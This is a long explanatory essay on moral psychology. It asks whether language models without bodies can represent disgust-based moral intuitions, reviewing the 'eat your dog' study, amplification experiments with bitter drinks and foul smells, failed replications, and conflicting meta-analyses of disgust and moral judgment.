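# How well language models without bodies represent moral intuitions grounded in disgust and bodily experience

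## What does it mean for a moral intuition to be grounded in the body?

One of the best-known test cases in moral psychology, the study of how people come to judge acts right or wrong, is a story about a family who eat their dog. A car kills the dog outside their house, and the family has heard that dog meat tastes good, so they cook the body and eat it for dinner. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) presented this story and several like it to 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. Interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the listener, and whether somebody should stop or punish the people involved. They also asked whether a country where people often did such things had a bad custom or merely a different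 one.

Among the adults, 72% said watching the family eat the dog would bother them. Only 23% thought the family might harm itself, mostly by falling ill, and 10% mentioned harm to somebody else. Yet 45% wanted someone to stop or punish the family, and 36% thought eating the dog was wrong in any country.

These answers were hard to explain under the leading theories of the time. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues held that people treat an act as a moral violation when it involves harm, injustice or a breach of rights. They had found that even young children think hitting is wrong everywhere, but think coming to school without a uniform is wrong only where the school has such a rule. On that account, anyone who sees no victim in the dog story should regard the dinner as the family's own business, but many people did not. When asked for a reason, some just restated the rule: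 "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." Seven of the twelve groups mostly condemned the stories. In those groups, whether people felt bothered matched their verdict about other countries in 70% of cases, and whether they saw harm matched it in 56%. In the four most permissive groups, perceived harm was the better predictor.

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) presents a general theory based on such results. Haidt argued that a quick flash of feeling produces the verdict and that reasoning comes afterwards to defend it, as a lawyer defends a client. He slightly overstated the earlier study's findings when he wrote that participants "usually" called the harmless acts universally wrong. Children did so in 69% of cases, but adults in only 44%.

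Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text and have no stomach, skin or sense of smell. If revulsion produces the human judgment about the dog, a system that cannot feel revulsion might get that judgment wrong. How strongly we should expect this depends on what the body contributes to the judgment.

### Disgust and purity

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe disgust as an emotion that makes people draw back from whatever caused it, often with nausea. Core disgust is revulsion at possible sources of disease or contamination, such as rotten food, vomit or corpses. Inbar and Pizarro, in *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment*, limit its triggers to food, certain animals and the products of the human body. People notice the nausea through interoception, the sensing of the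 body's internal state, which also covers heartbeat and hunger. According to *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), sensors in the organs send signals along the spinal cord and the vagus nerve to the brainstem. The signals then go to parts of the cortex such as the insula, which combine them into a map of how the body is doing.

Two kinds of disgust can affect a moral judgment. Integral disgust comes from the act being judged, like the revulsion a listener feels at the thought of the family's dinner. Incidental disgust comes from something unrelated, such as a bad smell in the room. Strohminger (2017), in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, gives the example of a juror who ate a bad egg salad sandwich before entering the courtroom. Experimenters like incidental disgust because they can vary it while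 keeping the story the same. But incidental disgust is present before the person hears about the act, while integral disgust can only begin afterwards. Strohminger argues that this difference in timing may change which details of the story stand out, so results about smells in the room may not apply to revulsion at the dinner.

A purity violation is an act that people condemn as degrading, defiling or unnatural, whether or not it harms anyone. Landy and Goodwin's examples include inappropriate sex acts, food taboos and misuse of the body. The term became common largely through Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and others developed after the dog study. The theory sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which some writers call sanctity. The anthropologist Richard Shweder had already described a similar concern in his "ethics of divinity",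 which treats a person as a spiritual being who must avoid pollution.

Purity and core disgust only partly overlap. The dog story involves both. But according to Inbar and Pizarro, Haidt and his collaborator Jesse Graham stretched the purity domain to include people who seem ruled by greed or anger. Greed has no physical feature, such as a smell, to trigger core disgust. Conversely, *On disgust and moral judgment* (Pizarro, Inbar and Helion, 2010) points out that most people find eating pig brains or picking one's nose in private disgusting but not immoral.

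### Three claims about the body

People who call a moral intuition "grounded in the body" may mean any of three things, and each has different implications for a model without a body.

The influence claim is that a bodily state alters a moral judgment as a person makes it, so that a listener who feels sick judges the family in the dog story more harshly than they otherwise would. Psychologists have mostly tested the incidental version, in which the feeling comes from something unrelated to the act, such as a smell in the room. The evidence for that version is poor. Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments and found a small effect, which vanished once they corrected for publication bias. Even if the influence claim were true, it would be a limited problem for a model that has to estimate how most people judge the story. The effects of incidental feelings average out across people. When the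 act itself causes the revulsion, people who hear about it tend to be revolted and tend to condemn it, so a model could learn to predict the verdict from the description without having the feeling. The model would have trouble mainly where the bodily state varies and nobody has described it, for example in predicting how a particular juror's lunch will affect their verdict.

The formation claim is that people acquire the concepts they later judge with over a lifetime of smelling, tasting and being sick, and that those concepts still reflect how people acquired them. Grounding in this sense is the link between a concept and the perceptions, actions and feelings through which people learn and use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* sets out the general thesis that the concepts a creature can have depend on the kind of body it has, so creatures with different bodies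 would understand the world differently. In one experiment supporting this thesis, Edmiston and Lupyan asked people either whether a swan has a beak, which calls for a mental picture, or whether it lays eggs, which does not. Visual interference made people worse only at questions that called for a mental picture. By analogy, the concept "rotten" might include something of the smell and the nausea.

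Critics of the thesis reply that thinking of a word may activate sensory and motor areas of the brain without that activity being part of the word's meaning. Philosophers also have not settled whether abstract concepts such as justice or morality have any sensory content. The dog story involves both concrete concepts, such as "dead dog" and "eat", and an abstract one, "wrong".

Of the three claims, the formation claim gives the most direct reason to doubt a model's accuracy, because the model acquired its concepts in a different way. If that affects the concepts themselves, the model's notion of rottenness should differ from a person's, and so should some of its judgments, perhaps in how it ranks unfamiliar acts that few people have written about. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson suggested that spherical beings could not form some human concepts. The encyclopedia's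 entry treats this as speculation, since no such beings exist to be tested. A language model is the nearest thing to one so far, though an imperfect example, because it learned from the words of people who have bodies.

The constitution claim is that a bodily feeling can be part of a moral judgment, not just a cause of it. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both cause the scone to rise, but only the baking powder is part of it. *Sentimentalism* (Kauppinen, 2012) draws the same distinction within the philosophical tradition that bases ethics on human reactions such as outrage and admiration. Some sentimentalists hold that emotions explain moral judgments, while others hold that moral judgments consist of emotions.

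A simple version of the constitution claim, on which condemning the dinner just is being disgusted by it, looks hard to defend. The pig brains case and the 1993 interviews are both evidence against it. In the interviews, even among the groups that relied most on feeling, being bothered by an act did not match condemning it everywhere in 30% of cases. A more careful version might require a special feeling of disapproval, or only a disposition to have one. If the best version of the claim is true, a model could agree with people about every act put to it and still not be making moral judgments, so counting its errors could not settle whether it makes them.

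### What a model learns from, and what it might get right

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and developers adjust its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. To predict well, the model has to pick up regularities in what people write, including what they write about dead pets and spoiled meat. The second stage, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

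Many models now take images as well as text, so "text-trained" is a matter of degree. Kadambi and colleagues describe the usual design, in which an encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers and an interface converts these into a form the language model can handle alongside words. A photograph of maggots on a pork chop gives a model information that a sentence about maggots leaves out, but it doesn't give the smell. Kadambi and colleagues think the lack of internal bodily states is more serious. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet given such models anything like hunger or the regulation of a body's state. Their argument about morality is mostly theoretical. The failures they cite are outside morality, such as not recognising a human figure in a pattern of dots, and they report that a later version of Google's Gemini did markedly better at this than an earlier one, though it also had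 no body.

"Representing" a moral intuition can mean predicting what people judge, or giving verdicts that resemble theirs when asked for one's own view. In the 1993 study, 10% of the Philadelphia students and 80% of the poorer Philadelphians wanted someone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog. A model that guessed both figures from a description of the two groups would be predicting well. The same model could easily say, when asked for its own view, that eating the dog was a private matter. Post-training strongly influences answers of that sort, so a permissive verdict may reflect the developer's preferences about tone and tolerance more than any ignorance of disgust.

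Finally, a model may or may not weigh the same features that people do. Two judges can both condemn the dinner, one because the meat might carry disease and the other because the dog was a member of the family. They would disagree if the story added that a vet had declared the meat safe. Haidt and colleagues measured something like this when they compared how well harm and discomfort predicted their participants' verdicts. Showing that a model weighs the same features as people is harder than showing that it reaches the same verdicts, because it takes many variants of a story. It is also more informative, because a model that reaches the common verdict from the wrong features is likely to fail on a new story.

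### The argument

The case for expecting trouble has two premises.

- Premise 1: Bodily experience shapes human moral judgment.
- Premise 2: A model cannot recover that influence from text.
- Conclusion: Models will misjudge the domains where the influence is strongest.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on which claim about the body it contains, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for another. An experiment with a foul smell is relevant to the influence claim but has little bearing on whether childhood encounters with vomit shaped anyone's concept of defilement. Psychologists have not settled the question either. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a primer on the debate, offers several possible ways to reconcile the conflicting findings.

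Premise 2 claims that writing lacks the relevant information, not just that models feel nothing. But people write a great deal about what revolts them, and the Philadelphia figures suggest that people pass on a good part of what matters in words. Across the five harmless stories given to adults, the students said they would be bothered 65% of the time, not far below the poorer adults' 73%. But the students wanted someone to intervene in only 19% of cases, compared with 63% for the poorer adults. The two groups had evidently learned to turn discomfort into condemnation differently, and bodily differences are unlikely to be the reason. If people learn this mostly through upbringing, religion and talk, a reader of enough text might pick up much of it. Text may still leave out the finer details of the discomfort itself.

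If lacking a body makes a model worse at representing moral intuitions, its errors should be concentrated where the body matters most. A model that was equally bad at judging theft, cruelty and dog-eating would not support that conclusion. Purity is the obvious domain to test, because the review *What Makes Moral Disgust Special?* reports that disgust responds more to bodily violations such as incest, while anger responds more to offences such as theft. But larger errors on purity could also result from post-training that discourages a model from condemning private conduct, or from a shortage of text from the communities that care most about purity. The argument also makes a narrower prediction that these rival explanations do not obviously share. Because the purity domain includes more than core disgust, a model should misjudge eating a dog more than it misjudges greed, even though Moral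 Foundations Theory can class both as purity violations.

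## Does feeling disgusted make people's moral judgments harsher?

The influence claim is the easiest of the three claims about the body to test. An experimenter disgusts one group of people but not another, gives both the same stories and compares their moral judgments. The amplification hypothesis is the prediction that incidental disgust will make the disgusted group judge more harshly.

Disgust is better than anger for testing whether a bodily feeling can change a moral judgment by itself. As Landy and Goodwin explain, people usually get angry because they think someone has done something wrong, so an experimenter who angers people has probably also made them think about wrongdoing. A bad smell can disgust people when nobody has done anything wrong. If the smell also made their moral judgments harsher, that would be good evidence that the feeling alone can have this effect.

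### From hypnosis to bitter drinks

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the earliest experiment of this kind in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained the word, and rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word appeared. Landy and Goodwin estimated the effect at d = 0.53 among 45 people and d = 0.25 in a follow-up with 63.

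The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some report g instead, which is almost the same but corrects for small samples.

In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues tried four other ways of disgusting people.

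| Source of disgust | People | d |
|---|---|---|
| A novelty "fart spray" in the room | 120 | 0.75 |
| A filthy work area | 43 | 0.13 |
| Writing about a disgusting memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| A film clip of a drug addict digging through a filthy public toilet | 133 | 0.27 |

Only the spray made people harsher overall. In the other three experiments, the effect appeared only among people high in private body consciousness, a questionnaire measure of how much attention someone pays to sensations inside the body. Schnall and colleagues also described a pilot study in which 43 people put an arm into a gooey, disgusting substance, with no effect on their judgments (d = -0.12).

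Schnall and two other colleagues then tried to remove disgust. Everyone watched the toilet scene, and some participants washed their hands afterwards. Those who washed judged less harshly than those who did not. The effect was large (d = 0.85), but the sample was only 43 people.

In a 2011 study, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a drink of water, sweet berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a bitter herbal digestive aid. They told participants that the study was about how arm movements affect thinking. Participants judged six of Wheatley and Haidt's stories, including one about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog, by marking a line that the experimenters scored from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). The researchers dropped three people who had guessed the hypothesis. Of the rest, only 15 had the bitter drink. Their ratings were on average 16.8 points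 higher than those of people who had water (d = 1.09) and 18.8 points higher than those of people who had punch (d = 1.22).

Some experimenters reported that disgust affected only judgments of purity violations. Angelika Seidel and Prinz played people the sound of someone vomiting. The sound made judgments of purity violations much harsher (d = 0.92) and left judgments of other offences unchanged (d = -0.06). Fewer than 60 people judged each kind of offence.

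### Repeating the experiments

David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the hand-washing experiment in 2014 with 126 people and found no difference in how harshly those who washed and those who did not judged others' actions (d = -0.02). This sample gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues had already found an effect in the opposite direction in 2010. In their experiments, people led to feel clean judged others more harshly than people led to feel dirty, perhaps because people who feel pure look down on those who are not.

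The bitter-drink experiment was an obvious one to repeat because it found a very large effect in a very small sample. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) pooled eleven repeats by students and their supervisors at eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Each lab registered its plans in advance and sent in a video of its procedure for other psychologists to check. Participants drank one of the three drinks in a single gulp, judged half of the stories, drank a second serving and judged the rest. The stories were about the man who eats his dog, a man who sleeps with his second cousin, a lawyer who looks for clients in an emergency room, a politician who takes bribes, a shoplifter and a library thief.

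People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water and about 2 for the sweet drink. But it barely changed their moral judgments. Those who drank it rated the acts 1.4 points higher (95% CI -0.9 to 3.6, g = 0.10) than those who drank water, and 0.7 points lower (95% CI -2.6 to 1.2, g = -0.05) than those who had the sweet drink. Both intervals are compatible with no effect, and neither comes close to the original result.

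A second analysis, a regression on individual participants' ratings, gave a more mixed answer. Ghelfi and colleagues reported significantly harsher judgments after the bitter drink than after water, but no significant difference between the bitter and sweet drinks. However, because of how they coded the three drinks, the term labelled "bitter minus control" compares water with the average of the two flavoured drinks. The regression estimates ratings about 2.3 points higher for bitter drinkers than for water drinkers, and about 2.7 points higher for sweet drinkers. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might explain the difference, and this fits the estimates much better than disgust does.

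The other parts of the original finding also failed to replicate. Eskine and colleagues had found a significant effect only among their 19 conservatives, but the 162 conservatives in the new data did not react significantly more strongly than the liberals. The two purity stories did not show the predicted pattern either. For the story about a man who eats his dog, bitter drinkers scored an estimated 1.7 points higher than water drinkers in the regression, but 3.4 points lower than sweet drinkers.

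The replication's six stories did not form a very consistent scale. People who condemned one act harshly did not necessarily condemn the others, so the average rating is a noisy measure. This is unlikely to explain why the two results differ so much, because Eskine and colleagues used the same stories. The replication also cannot exclude a very small effect. Landy and Goodwin calculated that an experiment would need about 1,300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.11, and Ghelfi and colleagues had fewer than 400 per drink.

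### Ice water and imitation vomit

Even if disgusted people judge more harshly than neutral people, that would not show that disgust in particular is the cause, because any other unpleasant feeling might have the same effect. Some earlier experimenters addressed this by comparing disgust with sadness. But sadness may fade faster than disgust, and in several of those experiments the sad participants felt less sad than the disgusted ones felt disgusted.

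Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, compared disgust with physical discomfort and had people make moral judgments during the unpleasant experience. In their first experiment, 77 students put a gloved hand into lukewarm water, ice water or a mixture of tinned soup, black beans and fried gluten that the experimenters said was vomit. The students rated moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, at 3.42 out of 7 in the lukewarm water condition, 3.62 in the fake vomit condition and 4.08 in the ice water condition. Only the difference between ice water and lukewarm water was significant.

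The ice water had produced a stronger feeling than the vomit, so Olatunji and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 61 students used their bare hands and the two experiences were about equally intense. This time the three groups did not differ in how wrong they rated purity violations or other offences.

They did find one difference in the punishments students recommended. Students with a hand in the vomit recommended more punishment for purity violations than for other offences, while students with a hand in ice water did the reverse. The averages offer little evidence that disgust made judgments harsher, although the pattern looks like support for a special link between disgust and purity. The vomit group's average for purity violations was 4.50, almost the same as the lukewarm group's 4.45, and the pattern came mostly from lower ratings elsewhere.

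Both experiments provide weak evidence because they had only 20 to 26 students per group, and the harsher judgments in ice water may be as unreliable as the early findings about disgust. The experiments are more useful as a criticism of earlier designs. If researchers compare disgust only with a neutral state, they cannot tell whether disgust or unpleasantness in general made the difference.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

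A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis included 31 published experiments and 19 unpublished ones. They had asked researchers and several professional mailing lists for unpublished results. The average effect across the 50 experiments was d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19.

The published experiments found an average effect of 0.17, and the unpublished ones 0.03. Publication bias would produce a gap like this, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which makes the effect look larger than it is. The gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.09), but the published experiments showed another sign of bias. Small experiments are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides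 of the true effect, but the small published experiments clustered on the high side.

Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many low results are missing, adds that many imaginary experiments as mirror images of the high ones, and recalculates the average. It added ten experiments to the published 31 and lowered their average to -0.01. This doesn't prove that the true effect is zero, because small experiments can also have larger effects for reasons other than missing results, such as stronger sources of disgust. Still, the unpublished experiments suggest an effect near zero without any imaginary data.

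The average of 0.11 may also be too high. The two largest effects in the collection came from a bargaining game, in which disgusted players more often turned down unfair offers of money. Without the three experiments that used such games, the average falls to 0.08. Many of the methods of inducing disgust may also have provoked disapproval. Someone who watches a drug addict search a toilet may disapprove of the addict, and someone who has to sit at a greasy desk may resent the experimenter. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as a plausible upper bound.

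They also tested a stronger hypothesis, that disgust can make people condemn acts that aren't wrong. Across 13 experiments, the average effect was d = 0.21. Published experiments again showed a larger effect (0.33) than unpublished ones (0.14), and there were too few experiments to settle the question.

*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) averaged 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found a much more favourable result, g = 0.40, which it took as support for the amplification hypothesis. The two teams averaged quite different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Landy and Goodwin's.

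- Salvo and colleagues included 40 studies of trait disgust, meaning how easily a person is disgusted in general. Most of these simply correlated one questionnaire with another, so they cannot show that feeling disgusted changes a judgment.
- They searched only for peer-reviewed work in English. Landy and Goodwin's unpublished experiments, which found almost nothing, had no counterpart in their data.
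- They counted a wider range of outcomes, among them political orientation, religiosity, guilt, trust and attitudes to other social groups. Landy and Goodwin left out studies of how much people like other groups, because they did not consider that a purely moral judgment.

Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of g = 0.30 across 61 studies of state disgust (disgust felt at the time), compared with 0.54 for studies of trait disgust. The 0.30 is their closest estimate of the effect of induced disgust, but not all 61 studies were experiments. The analysis included 49 correlational studies and only 40 trait studies, so at least nine of the correlational studies must be among the 61.

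Dropping the trait studies lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.30, which accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.40 and 0.11. Adding unpublished work lowered Landy and Goodwin's average from 0.17 to 0.11, which accounts for about a fifth. The rest is the difference between 0.30 and 0.17, both averages of mostly published studies. The wider range of outcomes and the remaining correlational studies probably account for part of that difference. Salvo and colleagues also included the original bitter-drink experiment but not its far larger replication, although their search ran to October 2021. This omission doesn't explain much, because counting the eleven replications as eleven more studies of equal weight would lower the average only from 0.30 to about 0.27.

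Salvo and colleagues tested for publication bias and found no evidence of it, but this is only weakly reassuring because they combined different study designs. The tests check whether smaller studies have larger effects. The trait studies had far more participants than the others (about 280 each, compared with 115) and also had larger effects, which could easily hide the usual sign of bias among the experiments.

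Their breakdown by type of manipulation supports the hypothesis less than the overall figure does. Seventeen studies using tastes, smells, sights, sounds or textures found an average effect of 0.41. The average was 0.05 in seven studies that put people in dirty surroundings and 0.00 in 21 that used cleansing or reminders of cleanliness. Results also varied widely within each group, so the average of zero for cleansing may combine effects in opposite directions.

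The effect also depended on whether the disgust had a target. When participants felt disgust at another person and then judged other people, the effect was 0.68. When their disgust had no target, which is the purest test of the amplification hypothesis, the effect on their judgments of others was -0.03 across eight studies. Salvo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the feeling and the judgment must be directed the same way, such as both at other people. A simpler explanation, based on Landy and Goodwin's worry about disapproval, is that disgust at a person often comes with disapproval of that person. The difference between the groups became only marginally significant once Salvo and colleagues removed extreme results.

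They also found that the link between disgust and moral judgment varied by culture, averaging 0.43 in Western countries and 0.06 in East and Southeast Asian ones. This comparison combined trait and state studies, and only 16 studies came from Asia, so it is weak evidence on whether inducing disgust, for example with a bad smell, affects moral judgments differently in the two regions.

The two meta-analyses also differ on purity. Landy and Goodwin found nearly the same effect for purity violations (0.10) as for other offences (0.11). Salvo and colleagues found a larger effect on what they call deontological morality (0.43) than on concern for other people's welfare (-0.20). Deontological morality concerns obedience to rules and includes much of the purity domain. Only five studies measured concern for welfare, however, and the comparison again included trait studies, so Landy and Goodwin's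 comparison is more relevant to induced disgust.

### The replies from Schnall and colleagues

Schnall, Haidt and their co-authors replied to Landy and Goodwin in 2015, arguing that the meta-analysis confirmed most of their findings but that Landy and Goodwin drew the wrong conclusions from it. In that reply and in the 2008 paper, they described conditions, called moderators, under which disgust should have a stronger effect. Researchers have since tested some of these moderators.

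Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.37 for tastes and smells, 0.13 for sights and almost nothing for imagined experiences. This seems to support the argument that tastes and smells are especially powerful, but the 0.37 appears to come from only four experiments. Two of them, which used a fart spray and a bitter drink, found large effects, and the other two found almost none. Ghelfi and colleagues could not reproduce the bitter drink effect, which was the largest of the four.

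Attention to the body is a more interesting possibility for the question of grounding. If disgust works through interoception, it should most affect people who notice what is going on inside their bodies, and three of the four 2008 experiments found that pattern. Ghelfi and colleagues did not measure body consciousness consistently, but they report that Johnson and colleagues tested it in a 2016 replication and found no sign that it mattered. Other researchers have proposed attentional control, mindfulness and skill at telling one's emotions apart as moderators. These proposals are reasonable, but researchers who can divide their participants in many ways will sometimes find an effect in one subgroup by chance, so each moderator needs its own replication.

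Schnall and colleagues also argued that disgust influences people only while they are unaware of the connection. Someone who realises that the drink is causing the bad feeling can set the feeling aside. The replication offers some support for this. Among participants who had no idea what the study was about, bitter drinkers gave an average rating of 72.4 and water drinkers 67.9, a significant difference. Among those who had guessed at least part of the hypothesis, bitter drinkers were slightly milder than water drinkers. But the unsuspecting sweet drinkers averaged 72.2, almost the same as the bitter drinkers, and hardly anyone found the sweet drink disgusting, so even if unawareness matters, these results do not support disgust as the explanation.

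Finally, Schnall and colleagues suggested that the gooey substance in their pilot study had no effect because it was so disgusting that people knew what was causing their feeling. Landy and Goodwin object that nobody has specified how much disgust is too much. Without a limit set in advance, a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss any failed experiment in which participants felt disgusted. The explanation also fits poorly with the bitter drink, because people can easily tell that a bad taste comes from something they have just swallowed.

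### What the effects amount to in points

The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale of wrongness, which are easier to picture than standardised effects. The differences for the drink experiments are as measured. Those for the meta-analyses are converted using the bitter-drink replication's data, in which one standard deviation was about 14 points.

| Estimate | Standardised effect | Points out of 100 |
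|---|---|---|
| Original bitter drink, against water | 1.09 | 16.8 |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitter against water | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitter against sweet | -0.05 | -0.7 |
| Landy and Goodwin, all 50 experiments | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Landy and Goodwin, published experiments after correction | -0.01 | -0.1 |
| Salvo and colleagues, all 101 studies | 0.40 | 5.6 |
| Salvo and colleagues, state disgust only | 0.30 | 4.2 |

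The conversion is rough, especially for Salvo and colleagues, because many of their studies did not measure wrongness. It also applies to ratings averaged over six stories. Ratings of a single story vary more from person to person, so the same standardised effect would equal more points for a single story.

The best estimate is that incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher by between zero and about two points. The four-point estimate from Salvo and colleagues is harder to believe because it comes from published studies, some of them correlational, and isn't corrected for bias. The content of the stories matters far more. In the replication, average ratings varied by 20 points across stories, from about 59 for the man who sleeps with his second cousin to about 79 for the corrupt politician. A language model that understood the stories as people do but didn't know what participants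 had drunk would probably lose only a point or two of accuracy in predicting a group's average rating. If models misjudge disgusting acts by much more than that, their inability to feel sick in the moment is unlikely to be the reason.

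## What other links between disgust and morality are well supported?

The experiments with foul smells and bitter drinks tested incidental disgust, not the integral disgust that comes from the act itself. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, compare incidental disgust to wind behind a bicycle, which makes the bicycle go faster but isn't what powers it. An effect of incidental disgust therefore doesn't show that moral judgment depends on disgust. A weak effect doesn't rule that out either, because a judgment that barely responds to a smell in the room could still depend on revulsion at the act.

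Psychologists have looked for other evidence that moral judgment depends on disgust. They have asked whether easily disgusted people judge more harshly, whether wrongdoing itself disgusts people, and whether a drug that calms the stomach makes moral judgments less harsh.

### People who disgust easily

Psychologists measure disgust sensitivity, or trait disgust, with questionnaires that ask, for example, how disgusted someone would be to see mould on old leftovers in the fridge. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined 512 effects from research with 72,443 people and found an average correlation of r = .23 between disgust sensitivity and harsher moral judgment. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), this is a modest link, and it means that someone in the more easily disgusted half of the population has about a 57% chance of also being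 in the harsher half. It is still equivalent to a d of about 0.47, roughly four times the average effect of induced disgust in Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis.

The link was stronger for sexual disgust than for disgust at sources of disease, and stronger for purity violations than for other wrongs. *Pathogens or promiscuity?* reports a sharper difference between the two kinds of disgust among 2,718 people from Australia, the United States and Brazil. After the researchers controlled for their overlap, only sexual disgust was associated with greater concern for the "binding" foundations (purity, loyalty and authority).

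This is awkward for a bodily explanation, because the kind of disgust that added little here includes nausea at rot and vomit, the experience a language model most obviously lacks. Sexual disgust may also partly be a moral attitude. Someone who disapproves of casual sex will probably report more disgust at it, so the questionnaire may measure some of the disapproval it is supposed to explain. Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues found a link closer to the senses in *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* (2019). In their preregistered study of 632 people, those more disgusted by body odours judged purity violations more harshly.

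Other emotions show such links too. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, asked 202 Americans to judge 21 acts set in a high school. Some were moral violations, such as pushing someone to the ground, some broke a school rule, and some were imprudent, such as eating junk food. The participants also imagined seven experiences, such as finding the mouldy leftovers, and rated how strongly each would make them feel various emotions. The table shows the correlation between each emotion and how wrong people thought the acts were.

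| Tendency to feel | Moral violations | Broken rules | Imprudent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted | .30 | .32 | .31 |
| Alert | .21 | .32 | .20 |
| Irritated | .18 | .26 | .36 |
| Angry | .05 | .31 | .41 |
| Afraid | -.07 | .28 | .32 |

Of the emotions studied, disgust had the strongest link with judgments of moral violations. But disgust sensitivity predicted harsher judgments of acts like eating junk food about as well as it did for violence. In later studies, Landy and Piazza found that people who were more sensitive to disgust also rated foolish students as less competent and made more extreme aesthetic judgments. Part of the correlation between disgust sensitivity and moral judgment may therefore come from people who react strongly to everything, or who tend to choose the ends of rating scales.

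Religion could also produce the correlation between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. Yu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *'Look not at what is contrary to propriety'*, combined 47 results from 48,971 people and found a correlation of .25 between religiosity and disgust sensitivity. If a religious upbringing teaches people both to find more things disgusting and to condemn more things, the two will be correlated even if nausea never affects moral judgments.

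Finally, the questionnaires record what people say about their feelings, which can differ from what their bodies do. *Review of the gastric physiology of disgust* (Alladin, Judson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which neither saliva nor facial muscle activity correlated significantly with how disgusted people said they felt.

### Disgust or anger?

According to the elicitation hypothesis, moral violations cause disgust. Salvo and colleagues found support for it, with an average effect of g = 0.55 across 78 studies. However, it is hard to know what people mean by "disgust", since someone can call a fraudulent banker disgusting without feeling sick. Landy's 2025 primer, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?*, treats elicitation separately from disgust sensitivity and incidental disgust.

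Many of the stories in this research contain corpses, faeces or incest, which would disgust people whether or not they saw anything immoral. In 2014 Edward Royzman and colleagues tested purity violations that involved none of these and found that people mostly responded with anger.

*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result from an experiment in which researchers coded people's facial expressions as they listened to recordings of moral violations. Purity violations produced more expressions of anger than of disgust, and also more smiles. This is only moderate evidence, because facial expressions are a less reliable guide to emotion than psychologists once thought.

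Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020), in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, reduced the problem of wording by asking people how "grossed out" they felt. In one story, Jason is baking his wife's birthday cake with flour that has weevils in it. In one version he sees them and bakes the cake anyway, and in another he doesn't notice them. Two other versions replace the weevils with bits of glass. Across 14 sets of stories like this, 237 Americans gave ratings from 0 to 6.

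Disgusting contents raised the "grossed out" ratings by 2.3 points and had no detectable effect on anger. Bad intentions raised anger by 2.4 points, but they also raised the "grossed out" ratings by 1.2 points, and this increase did not differ significantly between stories with and without disgusting contents. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether deliberate wrongdoing causes some real disgust or people use even "grossed out" loosely to express disapproval.

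Some of the disgust may be a response to the wrongdoer's character. Schaeffer and Wiggins combined an earlier experiment with two replications of their own in *Moral Disgust Is Elicited By Bad Moral Character, Not Merely Impurity Violations* (2019). They concluded that bad character causes disgust even without a purity violation, and that people who report this disgust are not just mislabelling anger. They presented the work as a conference poster, so it is limited evidence until it is published more fully.

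The connection also runs the other way, from disgust at a person to judgments of their morality. Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, told 275 people about John, who snacks on either dead skin from his feet or chips while watching television. John then either masturbates in a shop's toilet stall or shoplifts. People rated the skin-eating John as a more immoral person (4.59 out of 7, compared with 3.72), but did not rate the masturbation or shoplifting as significantly worse or want significantly more punishment for it. In a second experiment with 238 students, a man with disgusting habits got less moral credit for buying a stranger dinner than a man with merely odd habits.

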